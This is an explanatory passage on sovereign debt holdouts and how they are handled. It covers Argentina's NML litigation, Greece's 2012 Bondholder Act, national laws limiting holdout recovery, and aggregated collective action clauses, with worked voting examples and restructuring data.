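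In the earlier example of ten creditors, suppose that nine have accepted 6 each and the government then pays the last its full 10. Under such a clause, it would also owe the nine another 4 each, or 36 in total. In Argentina's case, the creditors who had accepted held over 90% of the defaulted debt. NML's supporters argued that the clause covered only voluntary offers, and that a court-ordered payment was not voluntary. It was uncertain how a judge would read the clause, and Griesa refused to suspend his order for the rest of the clause's term.

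The Rights Upon Future Offers (RUFO) clause lapsed on 31 December 2014. Fernández's government did not settle in its remaining year, so the clause was probably never the main obstacle. She had made refusing to pay the funds a political cause, and the Lock Law was still in force. Meanwhile, other holdouts won "me-too" injunctions modeled on NML's, which raised the cost of any settlement.

### The settlement

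Mauricio Macri won the presidency in November 2015 after promising free-market policies, and his government wanted to borrow abroad again. Daniel Pollack, a lawyer Griesa had appointed to mediate, then held three months of talks. According to The Fiscal Times, he warned the holdouts that if they kept refusing, "You will be forever locked in this negative embrace."

In early February 2016 the Dart family's firm and the fund Montreux Partners settled for $1.1 billion, according to Gresea's *Le gros lot pour les vautours*. On 29 February Pollack announced the main agreement, under which Elliott, Aurelius, Davidson Kempner and Bracebridge would receive about $4.65 billion. This consisted of 75% of their full judgments, a payment for claims outside New York and some of their legal costs. Together with earlier deals, the agreement covered more than 85% of the claims protected by injunctions, according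 to BNamericas' *Argentina and holdout funds reach agreement*.

Argentina planned to raise the money by selling new bonds, which it could not do while the injunctions were in force. Creditors who had not yet settled were therefore delaying payment to those who had. On 2 March Griesa agreed to lift the injunctions if Argentina repealed the laws against settling and paid those who had signed by the deadline. Many holdouts appealed, and on 13 April the appeals court ruled against them immediately after hearing the arguments. Argentina sold $16.5 billion of bonds, a record for an emerging market, and the injunctions ended on 22 April, according to Cravath, the law firm that represented it. Holdouts received more than $6 billion that day and more than $10 billion over the year. By then 99% of the debt had been settled, according to Makoff (2024) in *Argentina's Debt Saga 2001-2016*.

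NML received about $2.28 billion on bonds with $617 million in principal, or 3.7 times their face value. Most of the excess was interest that had built up over more than fourteen years. Elliott had proposed the change in New York law that let creditors collect interest on overdue interest. If NML paid 20 to 30 cents on the dollar on average, its bonds cost between $123 million and $185 million, and the settlement returned 12 to 18 times that. Even a twelvefold return over ten years is about 28% a year before legal costs. Creditors who accepted the exchange initially got bonds worth 25 to 29 cents on the dollar, but they ended up with more because they also received securities that paid out when Argentina's economy grew.

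### How far the precedent reaches

The appeals court tried to keep its ruling narrow, writing in 2013 that a government does not break its pari passu clause every time it pays one creditor and not another. It called Argentina "a uniquely recalcitrant debtor" and said that borrowers who disliked the outcome could draft a different clause. Bond lawyers did so in 2014, as part of a reform that also strengthened majority voting.

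Griesa narrowed the precedent further in December 2016, in *White Hawthorne v. Republic of Argentina*. Some remaining holdouts argued that Argentina was again paying other creditors and not them. He held that this alone did not breach the clause. Argentina had repealed the Lock Law and offered the holdouts terms that most of them accepted. A creditor who wants the NML remedy now has to show something like Argentina's earlier conduct, and few governments are likely to pass a law against paying their creditors after seeing what happened to Argentina.

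Creditors can still interrupt payments by other means. In August 2017 a creditor of the Republic of Congo persuaded a New York court to freeze an interest payment to the country's bondholders, which forced the country into default.

### How often creditors sue, and what happens

In more than 10,000 pages of court records, Schumacher and colleagues found 158 disputes from 1976 to 2010 between commercial creditors and 34 defaulting governments, almost all in US or UK courts. They left out small investors and counted all of a creditor's suits against the same government as one case, which reduced the 182 suits against Argentina in New York to 50.

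Creditors sued in about 5% of debt restructurings in the 1980s and in 30% to 50% after 2000. Specialised funds brought 65% of the cases filed after 2000. Five years after filing, about 70% of their suits were still running, compared with about 35% of other creditors' suits. The median claim was only $12 million. Of the 158 disputes, 85 were settled out of court, usually on unknown terms, and courts rejected the claim outright in 14. Schumacher, Trebesch and Enderlein (2015), in *What Explains Sovereign Debt Litigation?*, found that suits are more likely when creditors' losses are large.

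Alfaro reads the record differently, citing the IMF's 2012 view that holdouts had not generally been a major problem. The two accounts can be reconciled. Most creditors never sue, and most suits are small, but at least one creditor sued in nearly half of recent restructurings, and one can be enough to block a payment.

To measure the wider effect, the 2018 study compares how often developing countries sold bonds abroad in years with and without lawsuits.

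| Situation, 1980–2010 | Country-years | Years with a bond sale abroad | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| No default, current or recent | 3,220 | 458 | 14.2% |
| Any creditor lawsuit pending | 249 | 12 | 4.8% |
| Creditors trying to seize assets | 140 | 2 | 1.4% |
| Lawsuit pending, 2000s only | 110 | 0 | 0% |

A country in default would struggle to borrow even without lawsuits, so the comparison overstates their effect. After allowing for default, economic conditions and differences between countries, Schumacher and colleagues still find that attempts to seize assets are associated with a 24-percentage-point drop in the chance that a government borrows abroad through bonds or loans in a given year. The drop is 16 points when Argentina, Brazil and Peru are excluded. Private companies in the same countries kept borrowing abroad, so a general loss of confidence in the economy probably doesn't explain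 it. The data cannot rule out that some governments simply chose not to borrow. They also end before NML won its injunction, so they don't measure the injunction's effect.

### Contract enforcers or a cost to everyone else

Alfaro defends the holdouts by pointing to Argentina's conduct. Argentina refused to negotiate and understated its growth prospects, which the IMF said may have been deliberate. Griesa also found that it could afford to pay. Alfaro argues that if no creditor can ever enforce a contract, governments have less reason to make a fair offer and lenders have less reason to lend. On this view, the holdouts helped other lenders. Even the IMF, which worried about the injunction, had written in 2004 that effective enforcement increases the credit available to governments.

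The case against holdout funds is that enforcing their claims harms others. PRIME Economics' *Partial Justice* objects that such funds can overturn debt deals that nearly all creditors have agreed. NML had power over Argentina because it could stop payments to the 91% who had settled, and they received no interest from mid-2014 until 2016. The appeals court reasoned that Argentina had warned them of the litigation in the prospectus and that they could sue if it stopped paying. That is legally correct, but it leaves each of them to bring the kind of suit most had accepted a loss to avoid. Holdouts can also harm people who never bought a bond. In the Republic of Congo, a few creditors holding less than $500 million of debt blocked the country's oil exports for years.

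Stronger enforcement seems to make governments pay. Until mid-2017 Venezuela paid its bondholders in full and on time while its people went short of food and medicine, and press reports attributed this mainly to fear that creditors would seize its oil shipments and foreign assets. The case also shows that a threat strong enough to make a government pay when it can will put just as much pressure on a government that can't.

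The argument over Argentina is partly about how to tell those two kinds of government apart. Makoff, who used to run debt exchanges, thinks better voting clauses have essentially solved the holdout problem, though he grants that it took the Argentine litigation to make investors accept them. He also favors a US law that would let judges suspend creditors' suits for as long as a government keeps negotiating in good faith. A government in Sri Lanka's position could probably have relied on such a law throughout its restructuring. Argentina would have had a harder time qualifying in 2005, because it had passed the Lock Law and refused to discuss its offer.

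## Greece in 2012 and other changes of the voting rule by law

Argentina's congress could forbid the government to pay its holdouts, but it could not rewrite their contracts, because New York law governed the bonds. Greece's parliament had more power over its creditors, because Greek law governed €177.3 billion of the roughly €206 billion in bonds eligible for the restructuring of early 2012 (Zettelmeyer, Trebesch and Gulati 2013, *The Greek Debt Restructuring*). The Greek-law bonds had no majority clause, so their original terms let every holder refuse a change.

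On 23 February 2012, the Greek parliament passed Law 4050/2012, known as the Greek Bondholder Act, which gave bondholders a vote and made the result binding on all of them. Parliament could in theory have cut the payments directly by statute, but bondholders would probably have called that expropriation and might have challenged it under the Greek constitution, the European Convention on Human Rights or customary international law.

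### One count across all Greek-law bonds

The Act required holders of at least half the outstanding principal to take part, and two-thirds of the principal voting had to be in favour. Holders of one-third of the debt, about €59 billion, could therefore in principle bind everyone. Unlike under most New York clauses, a holder who ignored the invitation counted as neither a yes nor a no.

Greece also counted the votes together across every Greek-law government bond. At the turnout it got, opponents would have needed just over €53.8 billion of bonds to block the change. Even at 25 cents on the euro, that stake would have cost more than €13 billion. Hamilton Reserve Bank needed only a quarter of one $1 billion issue.

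Greece published its offer on 24 February and gave creditors until 8 March to answer, because a €14.4 billion bond fell due on 20 March. For each €1,000 of old debt, a creditor would receive €150 in short-term notes from the European Financial Stability Facility (EFSF), the euro area's rescue fund, and €315 in new Greek bonds maturing between 2023 and 2042. Creditors would also receive a security that would pay out if the economy grew faster than expected, but investors valued it at almost nothing.

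Holders of €161.4 billion of the bonds, or 91.05% of the total, took part in the vote, and holders of 94.23% of that amount voted in favour, according to the European Court of Human Rights' summary and judgment, *The “haircut” on bonds held by individuals geared to restructuring the Greek* (2016). Holders of €9.3 billion voted against, and holders of €15.9 billion did not vote. The Act bound both groups, so about €25 billion of debt changed terms without its owners' agreement.

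The face value of each old bond fell by 53.5%. Press reports put the loss at about 75%, because they compared the market value of the new package, some 23 cents on the euro, with full and immediate repayment. But most of the old bonds were not due for years, and Greece might well have defaulted on them. Zettelmeyer and colleagues therefore compare the new package with what the old bonds would have been worth if investors had considered them as risky as the new ones. That gives a loss of between 59% and 65%, still among the largest that a middle- or high-income country has imposed in recent decades.

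### Why the majority agreed

Many bondholders voted yes for reasons that had little to do with the offer. European banks and insurers held much of the debt, and their regulators and governments wanted the deal to succeed. Commerzbank's chief executive, Martin Blessing, said taking part was "as voluntary as a confession during the Spanish inquisition". Greece also borrowed €25 billion from the EFSF to rebuild the capital of Greek banks, which effectively made up their losses. Greek pension funds took the same cut and suffered heavy losses.

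Institutions open to official pressure held at most €120 billion of the nearly €200 billion that creditors eventually exchanged. The EFSF notes did much to persuade the other creditors. They made up almost two-thirds of the value of the package, and creditors would keep them whatever happened to Greece afterwards. The notes were worth 15% of the old face value, whereas the average cash payment in 180 restructurings since 1975 was 3.6%. Venizelos (2020), who was Greece's finance minister during the restructuring, calls the operation exceptional in *The Influence of the 2012 Restructuring*, partly because institutional creditors funded all of it. Few governments in default could offer their creditors €30 billion.

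The single count also let some holders outvote others with different interests. Everyone received the same package, whether their old bond was due in three weeks or thirty years. Holders of bonds due within a year lost 75% or more, while those with bonds maturing after 2025 lost less than half. The issue due on 20 March made up at most about 8% of the pool, so its holders could not have stopped the change even if they had all voted no. In a separate vote they would almost certainly have refused. Some were funds that had bought the bonds cheaply in the hope of full repayment, and Greece and its official lenders may have been glad to impose losses on them. But a pensioner holding that bond would have taken the same loss under the same rule, and later bond contracts with aggregated voting had to address this problem.

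The European Central Bank (ECB) was Greece's largest bondholder, with €42.7 billion. Just before the offer, Greece swapped the ECB's bonds for a new series with identical payments that was not part of the exchange, so the ECB neither voted nor lost anything. Greece did the same for the €13.5 billion that national central banks held.

### Bonds beyond parliament's reach

About €20 billion of the eligible bonds were under English law, and a few others were under Swiss, Japanese or Italian law. The English-law bonds already had majority clauses, but the holders of each issue voted separately. Holders of 16 foreign-law issues rejected the change, and one more vote failed for lack of a quorum. Greece didn't attempt a vote on another seven issues, in some cases because local securities rules made one impractical in the time available. In total, 71% of the foreign-law debt was exchanged, compared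 with all of the Greek-law debt covered by the Act.

By the end of April creditors had exchanged €199.2 billion, or 96.9% of the eligible total, and Greece's debt had fallen by about €107 billion. Holdouts kept €6.4 billion of bonds, nearly all under foreign law. The Act did not cover the rest, a state-guaranteed bond issued by Athens's public transport company.

Three days before the deadline, Venizelos had warned that anyone expecting to hold out and be paid in full was mistaken. On 15 May Greece repaid the first of the holdouts' bonds, worth €435 million, in full. According to press reports, the Dart family's firm, which had also sued Brazil and Argentina, owned almost all of it. By July 2013 seven of the holdouts' bonds had matured, and Greece had paid them all. Zettelmeyer and colleagues attribute this leniency to the compromise behind the exchange, since European governments and the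 ECB would not have agreed to a harder line. They expect the leniency to make later restructurings in Europe more difficult, because creditors have seen that refusing can be profitable.

A legislature can bind holdouts only within its jurisdiction. Two investors who held Greek government debt with similar payment dates could get very different results solely because their contracts were under different countries' laws. A national statute restraining AI developers would have the same limit.

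Greece issued its new bonds under English law, and Zettelmeyer and colleagues count this among the features that made the offer attractive to investors who had just watched parliament change their contracts. Parliament thereby gave up the power to change the new bonds' terms by law. A government that expects to need that power again would have to persuade investors to go on lending under its own law, probably at a higher interest rate.

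### Challenges in court

Greece's highest administrative court, the Council of State, rejected the first suits in 2014. It held that when a debtor cannot pay everybody, equal treatment means paying each creditor in proportion to its claim, which requires binding creditors who disagree.

In *Mamatas and Others v. Greece*, 6,320 individuals who each held between €10,000 and €1.51 million of Greek public debt took Greece to the European Court of Human Rights. Individuals as a group owned about 1% of the public debt and had no part in the negotiations. Officials had told them that the cut would not apply to them. In December 2011 the IMF asked Greece to include all private creditors.

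The court ruled unanimously against them on 21 July 2016. It accepted that the forced exchange interfered with their property, but found that it served a public interest and was proportionate. It reasoned that their loss should be measured against the bonds' value when the Act passed, and that Greece would probably have been unable to pay the full amount anyway. It also found that a plan requiring everyone's consent would almost certainly have collapsed. Finally, the court said that holders who feared the vote could have sold their bonds. This argument is weaker, because by February 2012 the market price already reflected the expected cut, so selling would have locked in most of the loss.

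The applicants also argued that Greece should have treated small savers differently from banks. The court answered that an announced exemption would have caused a rush to move bonds into the exempt category, leaving less debt to cut and a deeper cut for everyone else. It also saw no fair way to decide who would be exempt, since some of the individuals had invested far more than some companies.

In 2015 the General Court of the European Union dismissed a damages claim by some 200 Italian investors over the ECB's special treatment. It held that the central banks had bought their bonds for public purposes and so were not in the same position as people investing for profit.

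Investment arbitration failed on the narrower ground of jurisdiction. Poštová banka, a Slovak bank, and its Cypriot shareholder Istrokapital brought claims under Greece's investment treaties with Slovakia and Cyprus. In April 2015 a tribunal at the World Bank's arbitration centre decided that it had no jurisdiction, because government bonds did not count as investments under the Slovak treaty and Istrokapital could not claim for assets that belonged to the bank. It did not rule on whether the exchange was lawful. An earlier tribunal had accepted jurisdiction over Italian bondholders' claims against Argentina under a treaty with broader wording, so the result might differ for a government with other treaties.

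Grund, who compared the litigation in several countries, reported that many other suits were still open in early 2016. That March, Germany's Federal Court of Justice dismissed claims by German investors, holding that Greece was immune from suit because it had acted as a sovereign when it changed the bonds by statute.

### Capping what a holdout can collect

Other countries have tried to discourage holdouts in debts that aren't their own. Chatham Partners' *Legislative Measures for Successful Sovereign Debt Restructuring* (2024) distinguishes two methods. A legislature can change the law that governs the contract, and courts almost everywhere will respect the result, but borrowers and lenders can avoid it by choosing another country's law. A legislature can also limit what creditors may enforce in its own courts, whatever law the contract names. This limit is harder to avoid but protects only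 the debtor's assets in that country.

The United Kingdom's Debt Relief (Developing Countries) Act 2010 caps what creditors can recover on old debts of countries eligible for the Heavily Indebted Poor Countries initiative, the debt relief scheme of the IMF and World Bank. A creditor can recover only what it would have received under the scheme, or 33% of the claim if the country has not yet qualified. The cap also applies to foreign judgments, but the debtor loses its protection if it does not offer to settle on comparable terms. Parliament first passed the Act for one year and made it permanent in 2011. In 2023 a House of Commons committee recommended that the government consider new legislation for later debt relief schemes, but the government declined "for the time being".

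Belgium's 2015 law limits certain creditors to the price they paid for the debt. The limit applies if the sum claimed is manifestly disproportionate to that price and at least one other condition holds, for instance that the state was insolvent at the time of purchase, or that the creditor refused to join a restructuring or habitually sues. If Argentina's figures were right, such a cap would have reduced NML's $832 million claim to $48.7 million. NML challenged the law, and Belgium's constitutional court upheld it in 2018. Belgium is a small market for government bonds, but Elliott blocked Peru's payment there.

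A French law of 2016 is closer to the Greek vote. If creditors holding at least 66% of the eligible debt accept new terms and those terms take effect, a holdout covered by the law can seize assets in France only up to the amount it would have received by accepting. The law covers debts of countries that received development aid if the creditor bought them after a default or after the government had proposed new terms. The creditor must also disclose what it paid for the debt, with an auditor's certificate.

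A New York law would matter more than any of these, because about $800 billion of developing countries' debt is under New York law, according to Bloomberg Government's *NY Bill Targeting Debt Restructuring Holdouts Stalls in Assembly* (2024). One group of bills would revive champerty as a defence for governments by removing the exemption that the state created in 2004 for claims above $500,000. A bill failed in the Assembly in 2024. The next one passed the Senate on 4 June 2025 but stayed in an Assembly committee, according to Octus' *NY State Assembly Adjourns Without Passing Sovereign Debt Champerty Bill*.

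Legislators tried again in 2026 with a bill that would let courts dismiss claims by creditors who bought the debt mainly to sue, and would replace the fixed 9% interest that builds up before judgment with a market rate (Insurance Journal, April 2026). The second change might matter as much as the first, because interest accounted for most of what NML collected above face value. The bill passed the Senate on 2 June, but Insurance Journal (2026) reported two days later that Assembly leaders had not committed to bringing it forward. The Assembly's session ended on 5 June (NYPIRG, *The 2026 Legislative Session Staggers to a Close*, 2026), and it is not clear whether the Assembly voted on the bill before then.

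A second proposal, the Sovereign Debt Stability Act, would go much further. It would let a government choose between two procedures. In the first, modelled on US corporate bankruptcy, creditors would vote on a plan. The second would cap what creditors can recover, based on the burden-sharing standards of international debt relief schemes. Critics call those standards vague. BillTrack50 lists the bill as in committee since 7 January 2026.

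Supporters of such laws stress the harm done by delay. Farah-Yacoub and colleagues report that it takes 7.9 years on average to reach a restructuring that ends a default for at least two years, and that the poorest suffer most in the meantime. People disagree about how much of the delay holdouts cause. Chatham Partners suggest that creditors hesitate because they fear others will get better terms later, and mention Zambia, which needed four years. Farah-Yacoub and colleagues note that observers largely blame Zambia's delays on other governments that had lent to it, and a champerty bill would do little about such delays.

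Financial trade associations say the 2026 bill would raise borrowing costs, tempt governments to provoke lawsuits and push bond sales out of New York, according to PYMNTS's *New York Assembly Considers Vote on Sovereign Debt Lawsuit Restrictions*. Supporters can cite a House of Commons assessment, which found that the British Act had not raised borrowing costs or harmed London. But that Act applies only to debts incurred before it took effect, so it gave lenders little reason to charge more for new loans. It therefore provides little evidence about the New York bill, which could affect future lending too. London is the most likely place for bond sales to go, since English law already governs nearly all international sovereign bonds not governed by New York law. If New York and Britain both adopted similar rules, borrowers and lenders would have few established alternatives.

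## Aggregated voting across bond issues since 2014

Greece could pool its bondholders' votes because its parliament had written the rule. A government that borrows under foreign law needs such a rule in its contracts, and few had one before 2014. Uruguay included a clause for voting across several series in the bonds from its 2003 restructuring, and Argentina and the Dominican Republic did the same in 2005. Argentina's version required approval from holders of 85% of all the series combined and at least two-thirds of each one, so a fund with just over a third of one small issue could still keep that issue out of a deal (Fang, Schumacher and Trebesch 2021, *Restructuring Sovereign Bonds*).

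In 2013, while the NML case was under way, the US Treasury convened a group of officials, lawyers, investors and borrowing governments to draft stronger clauses. The International Capital Market Association (ICMA), a trade body for the bond market, published the new model clauses on 29 August 2014. ICMA (2014) cited the possible worldwide fallout from Argentina's default. The IMF endorsed the clauses' main features that October. The package included a new pari passu clause that blocked the argument NML had used, by stating that a government has no duty to pay holdouts proportionally when it pays other creditors.

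According to Gulati and Weidemaier (2020), in *The Argentine Re-Designation Drama*, the drafters wanted a large majority to be able to overrule holdouts, but they also wanted to limit how far a government could coerce its creditors. These aims are hard to reconcile because making a vote easier to win also makes it easier to misuse.

### Three ways to count the votes

ICMA's *Standard Aggregated Collective Action Clauses* (2015), the English-law version of the text, offers a government three routes for changing payment terms.

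| Route | All series together | Each series | Condition on the offer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Series by series | – | At least 75% | None |
| Two-limb | At least two-thirds | More than half | None |
| Single-limb | At least 75% | – | "Uniformly applicable" |

The first route is the older single-series clause. ICMA added the single-limb route to its proposal in June 2014, after comments on an earlier draft. It argued in its *Sovereign Bond Consultation Paper June Supplement* (2014) that pooling the votes should discourage dissenting creditors from buying stakes large enough to block a deal that most others accept.

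The government chooses the voting method and names the series it wants to pool in a notice sent 21 to 45 days before the meeting. It can sort its bonds into groups and hold a pooled vote in each. It can pool only bonds whose contracts contain the new clause or something very close to it, so holders of older bonds vote separately. It must also publish an account of its finances, its debts and its plans for creditors outside the vote.

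All the percentages are shares of outstanding principal, under New York law and now English law too, so not voting has the same effect as voting no.

### What "uniformly applicable" protects

Suppose a government has three bond series outstanding, A with 50, B with 30 and C with 20, and can afford to pay everyone 58 cents on the dollar. If the only requirement were a 75% vote across all three series combined, the government could instead offer A and B 70 cents and C 10 cents, at the same total cost. The holders of A and B would vote yes, and because they own 80% of the debt, the holders of C could not block the offer.

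The uniformly applicable condition rules this out, because the holders of A and B can impose on C only terms that they also accept for themselves. The government must invite every holder in the pool to swap on the same terms, either for the same new bond or for a choice from an identical menu. Holders who pick the same option must get the same amount per dollar of principal and the same amount per dollar of unpaid interest. The government can instead amend the old bonds, provided that they all end up with identical terms apart from the currency. When it announced the revised text, ICMA (2015) said that it had refined this condition to make it clearer.

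Identical terms can still cause very different losses, as holders of Greece's shortest bonds found in 2012. Suppose A is a twenty-year bond that pays little interest and trades at 40 cents, while C falls due next year and trades at 65. Exchanging each for a new bond worth 50 cents gives A's holders a gain and C's holders a heavy loss, yet the offer meets the condition. According to the IMF's *The International Architecture for Resolving Sovereign Debt Involving Private-Sector Creditors* (2020), a uniform offer works best when investors hold a range of maturities and judge the offer by its effect on their whole portfolio. Otherwise the government can split the pool into groups of similar bonds and tailor an offer to each. Each group must then reach 75% on its own, and a blocking stake in a smaller group costs less to buy.

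The two-limb route lets the government offer different terms to different series. A separate vote protects the holders of each series, because the offer fails in their series unless holders of more than half of it agree.

### The cost of blocking each route

Suppose a fund that wants to hold out buys 6 of the 20 units in series C. It owns 30% of the series, so at most 70% can vote yes and the series-by-series route fails there. The fund cannot block the two-limb route on its own, because the other holders own 94% of the whole pool and 70% of series C, both above the thresholds.

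If the fund buys 11 units instead, it owns 55% of C. Only 45% of the series can then vote yes, so the fund can block the two-limb route. The government can still win a single-limb vote with 89% of the pool. Even if the fund bought all of C, the holders of A and B could outvote it with 80%. To block a single-limb vote, the fund would need more than 25 units, so it would have to buy into a second series.

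The next table scales the example up to a $10 billion debt trading at 40 cents on the dollar and gives the cost of the cheapest blocking stake.

| Route | Smallest blocking stake | Cost at 40 cents |
|---|---|---|
| Series by series | Just over $500 million of series C | $200 million |
| Two-limb | $1 billion of series C | $400 million |
| Single-limb | Just over $2.5 billion of any series | $1 billion |

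The single-limb route isn't always the easiest for the government, though. If 72% of the holders in every series support a proposal, a single-limb vote fails but a two-limb vote passes. The single-limb route helps most against a fund that concentrates on one issue, as Hamilton Reserve Bank did in Sri Lanka. The two-limb route works better when opposition is spread evenly across all the bonds.

Pooling also helps small borrowers less. The IMF's 2020 review warns that in low-income countries with little debt outstanding, a holdout could block even a single-limb vote fairly cheaply. NML's claims on Argentina, with $617 million in principal, would have been enough to block a vote in any pool smaller than about $2.5 billion.

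### Dropping a series after the vote

Governments can exploit the rules by choosing who votes, just as holdouts can by buying a blocking stake. In 2020, Argentina and Ecuador became the first to use the new clauses, when they restructured $65.5 billion and $17.4 billion of international bonds. Both told creditors they might "redesignate" the pool, meaning they could change which series they counted together even after the offer had closed. *The Argentine collective action clause controversy* (Buchheit and Gulati, 2020) describes the dispute that followed as bitter.

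In the example, suppose the government tries a two-limb vote and gets 70% support in A, 70% in B and only 10% in C. Support across the pool is 35 + 21 + 2, or 58%, and the offer fails. If the government can drop C after seeing these figures, a tactic creditors called gerrymandering, the pool shrinks to 80 units, with 56 in favor. Support is now 70%, with more than half in each remaining series, so the offer binds the holders of the 24 units in A and B who voted no.

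Ecuador's bonds used the first version of ICMA's text, which set no explicit limit on redesignation. Argentina's used a later New York version, under which the choice of series is "final for the purpose of that vote", according to *Keeping Cosy by the Dumpster Fire* (2020), a post on the debt law blog Credit Slips. Argentina therefore asked bondholders, in the same offer, to consent to changing that term. The post listed redesignation as one of the government's "two sins" against the clauses.

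Some legal scholars thought Argentina could have changed the pool without any amendment while the offer was open. But that would have changed the offer, and anyone who had already voted could have withdrawn. The amendment would have let the government change the pool after the deadline and keep the votes. A holder of series A might have agreed to a loss only because holders of series C would share it. If redesignation then removed series C from the pool, the series A holder would still take the loss, while series C holders kept their old claims in full.

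There is a reasonable case for some flexibility, because under the two-limb route one hostile series could otherwise block a deal that all the others want, giving a holdout more power than the drafters intended. Redesignation lets the willing series go ahead. The main problem was that holders had to commit before they knew which series would be in the pool.

### Voting a second time

Argentina also warned creditors who refused its offer that it might later use a tactic commentators named "Pac-Man". The government first completes an exchange with the series that accept. It then makes everybody a new offer on slightly better terms and counts all the votes together under the single-limb rule. According to an abstract in Credit Slips' *The Argentine 2020 Restructuring Drama* (2021), both countries combined this repeated voting with redesignation in their legal strategy.

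In the example, all 80 units of A and B now consist of new bonds. Their holders have already taken the loss, so even a small improvement makes them better off, including those who voted no the first time. The government, which started with 58% support, needs 75 of the 100 units. If holders of 75 of those 80 agree, the vote binds series C too, even if the 90% of its holders who rejected the first offer still object.

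The tactic works less well after a deep cut in face value, because votes are proportional to principal. If the first exchange had halved the face value of A and B, their holders would have 40 votes to C's 20, which is two-thirds of the pool and short of the 75% needed.

Creditors in both countries accepted the deals only after winning limits on these tactics in the new bonds. A government can redesignate the pool only if it gives holders five business days after the offer closes to withdraw their votes, or if holders of more than two-thirds of the original pool approved the offer. It can use the repeated vote only if holders of more than 75% of all the bonds in the first offer accepted it. Otherwise it must wait at least 36 months before using a single-limb vote on the remaining holdouts.

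Under these limits, the government in the example would have had to let A's and B's holders reconsider once it dropped C, and then wait three years before turning to C. A fund would still have to decide whether to hold an unpaid bond for that long, but it would have time to sue. The limits are terms of Argentina's and Ecuador's new bonds, so they protect other countries' creditors only if those countries have copied them.

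### Making refusal less attractive

Argentina and Ecuador also used older methods that work without binding anyone. Ecuador made its offer conditional on 80% participation after the clauses had taken effect. Such a minimum reassures a creditor that it won't be one of the few to accept a loss. Argentina's condition was more complicated and gave little reassurance, because the government could have met it with as little as 42% acceptance before applying the clauses, or about 60% after.

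Ecuador's offer also used exit consents, in which departing holders vote to strip protections from the bonds they leave behind. The consents removed provisions that protected holders against being left with inferior terms. ICMA's text makes this harder than it once was. Most non-payment terms can be changed by a simple majority, but the bond's ranking, its governing law and the government's waiver of immunity are reserved matters, which have a higher threshold. Any change made as part of an exchange that would leave the old bonds with worse terms than the new ones is also a reserved matter.

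Ecuador and Argentina also gave worse terms to holders whom the vote bound against their will. In Ecuador, holders who accepted the offer received an extra bond covering 86% of certain unpaid interest. Those who didn't accept received nothing for that interest, and their payment terms were changed to match those of the 2040 bond, the last of the new bonds to mature. In Argentina, some of the holders who hadn't accepted received the least favourable maturities and lost the right to share in any better offer the government made later.

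The IMF considers the new penalty a stronger incentive than the usual exit consent. The penalty reduces the holder's claim to principal and interest, which an exit consent leaves intact. It also falls on holders who missed the deadline by accident, which is harder to defend. Both countries used the two-limb route, so the uniformly applicable condition, which covers only single-limb votes, did not apply.

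### What the simulations show

Fang and colleagues compiled the first bond-level dataset of its kind, covering 418 bonds in 23 restructurings between 1994 and 2015. Holdout rates ranged from zero to 100%. They were higher for smaller issues, for bonds under foreign law, and especially for bonds whose holders stood to lose more. A loss 25 percentage points larger was associated with a holdout rate about 9 points higher.

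They then used the acceptance rates in three large restructurings to calculate what would have happened under each type of clause if every bond had contained it.

| Restructuring | Accepted before any vote | Series by series, 75% | Two-limb | Single-limb |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uruguay, 2003 | 91.3% | 93.8% | Nearly 100% | 100% |
| Argentina, 2005 | 80.3% | 85.2% | 98.1% | 100% |
| Greece, 2012, foreign-law bonds | 61% | 71% | 73% | 100%, but only if pooled with the Greek-law bonds |

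In Argentina's case, a separate vote in each series would have brought in only another 5% of the debt, because about half the bonds, mostly small issues, had acceptance rates below 75%. The two-limb route would have left out only nine bonds, held mostly by distressed-debt funds. These are the creditors who later sued, so a clause that reached 98.1% could still have left Argentina facing much of the same litigation.

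The 80.3% figure comes from a sample of 145 of the 315 securities in the offer, and Argentina's overall acceptance rate was 76%. The simulation used a two-thirds threshold for the single-limb vote. At ICMA's 75% threshold, the government would have won by about one percentage point, and the result might have changed if opponents had held a little under $1 billion more of the bonds.

Fang and colleagues call the exercise naive because it assumes that the same holders would have accepted the offer regardless of the clause in the contract. Their data give that assumption some support, since bonds with majority clauses did not have significantly higher acceptance before the vote. But the exercise also assumes that the offers would have been the same. A government that had tailored its terms to each bond would have had to replace them with a single offer or menu to use the single-limb route, and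 some holders would have answered differently.

Across all the restructurings, bonds with a majority clause ended with holdout rates 10 to 20 percentage points lower than bonds without one. The clauses made little difference where losses were small, but a considerable one where losses were 30% or more. The estimated effect of single-limb voting was more than five times that of series-by-series voting, but all the single-limb cases were Greek. The Greek parliament set the voting threshold when the deal was largely settled and officials already had a good idea of what creditors would accept. The estimate is therefore weak evidence about clauses that investors agree to years before a crisis.

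### The votes since 2020

The IMF's 2020 review found that restructurings since 2014 took 1.2 years on average, compared with 3.5 years between 1978 and 2010, and credited aggregated voting clauses with much of the improvement. The clauses produced full participation in over half the cases, and no creditor sued where a government used them. But most of these governments restructured before defaulting, and such deals have always been quicker, taking about one year compared with five for those after default, so the clauses probably deserve less credit than the raw comparison suggests.

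Later restructurings were slower. The IMF's *A Stocktaking of the Current International Architecture for Resolving Sovereign Debt* (2025) covers eight countries that restructured between 2020 and 2024, taking 2.5 years on average. Most had already defaulted, and several had to settle with other governments before they could deal with bondholders. Once governments made bondholders an offer, support was very high.

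| Country | How it counted the votes | Support |
|---|---|---|
| Ecuador (2020) | Mainly two-limb | 98% |
| Argentina (2020) | Mainly two-limb | Over 93% |
| Suriname | Two series, separately | 92% and 97% |
| Zambia | Three series, separately | 92% to 96% |
| Ghana | Two-limb for 12 series, three separately | 99% in the pool, 92% to 99% in the others |
| Ukraine | Two-limb for 14 series | 97%, and at least 95% in each series |
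| Sri Lanka | Two-limb for seven series, four separately | Over 96% in the pool, 96% to 99% in three others, below 75% in the 2022 bond |

The exception was the Sri Lankan issue in which Hamilton Reserve Bank had its stake, and the IMF counts it as the only holdout case of the period. It is good evidence that separate voting is weak. The other results in the table are harder to interpret because the votes were lopsided enough to pass under any of the three routes, so the clauses bound only a few percent of holders in each country.

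No government had used the single-limb route by the time of the 2025 review. Fang and colleagues suggest that it may work as a threat, because creditors have little reason to hold out if they know the government could pool every vote. That is plausible for Argentina and Ecuador. But Suriname and Zambia held separate votes and won about as much support, so high support doesn't seem to depend on pooling.

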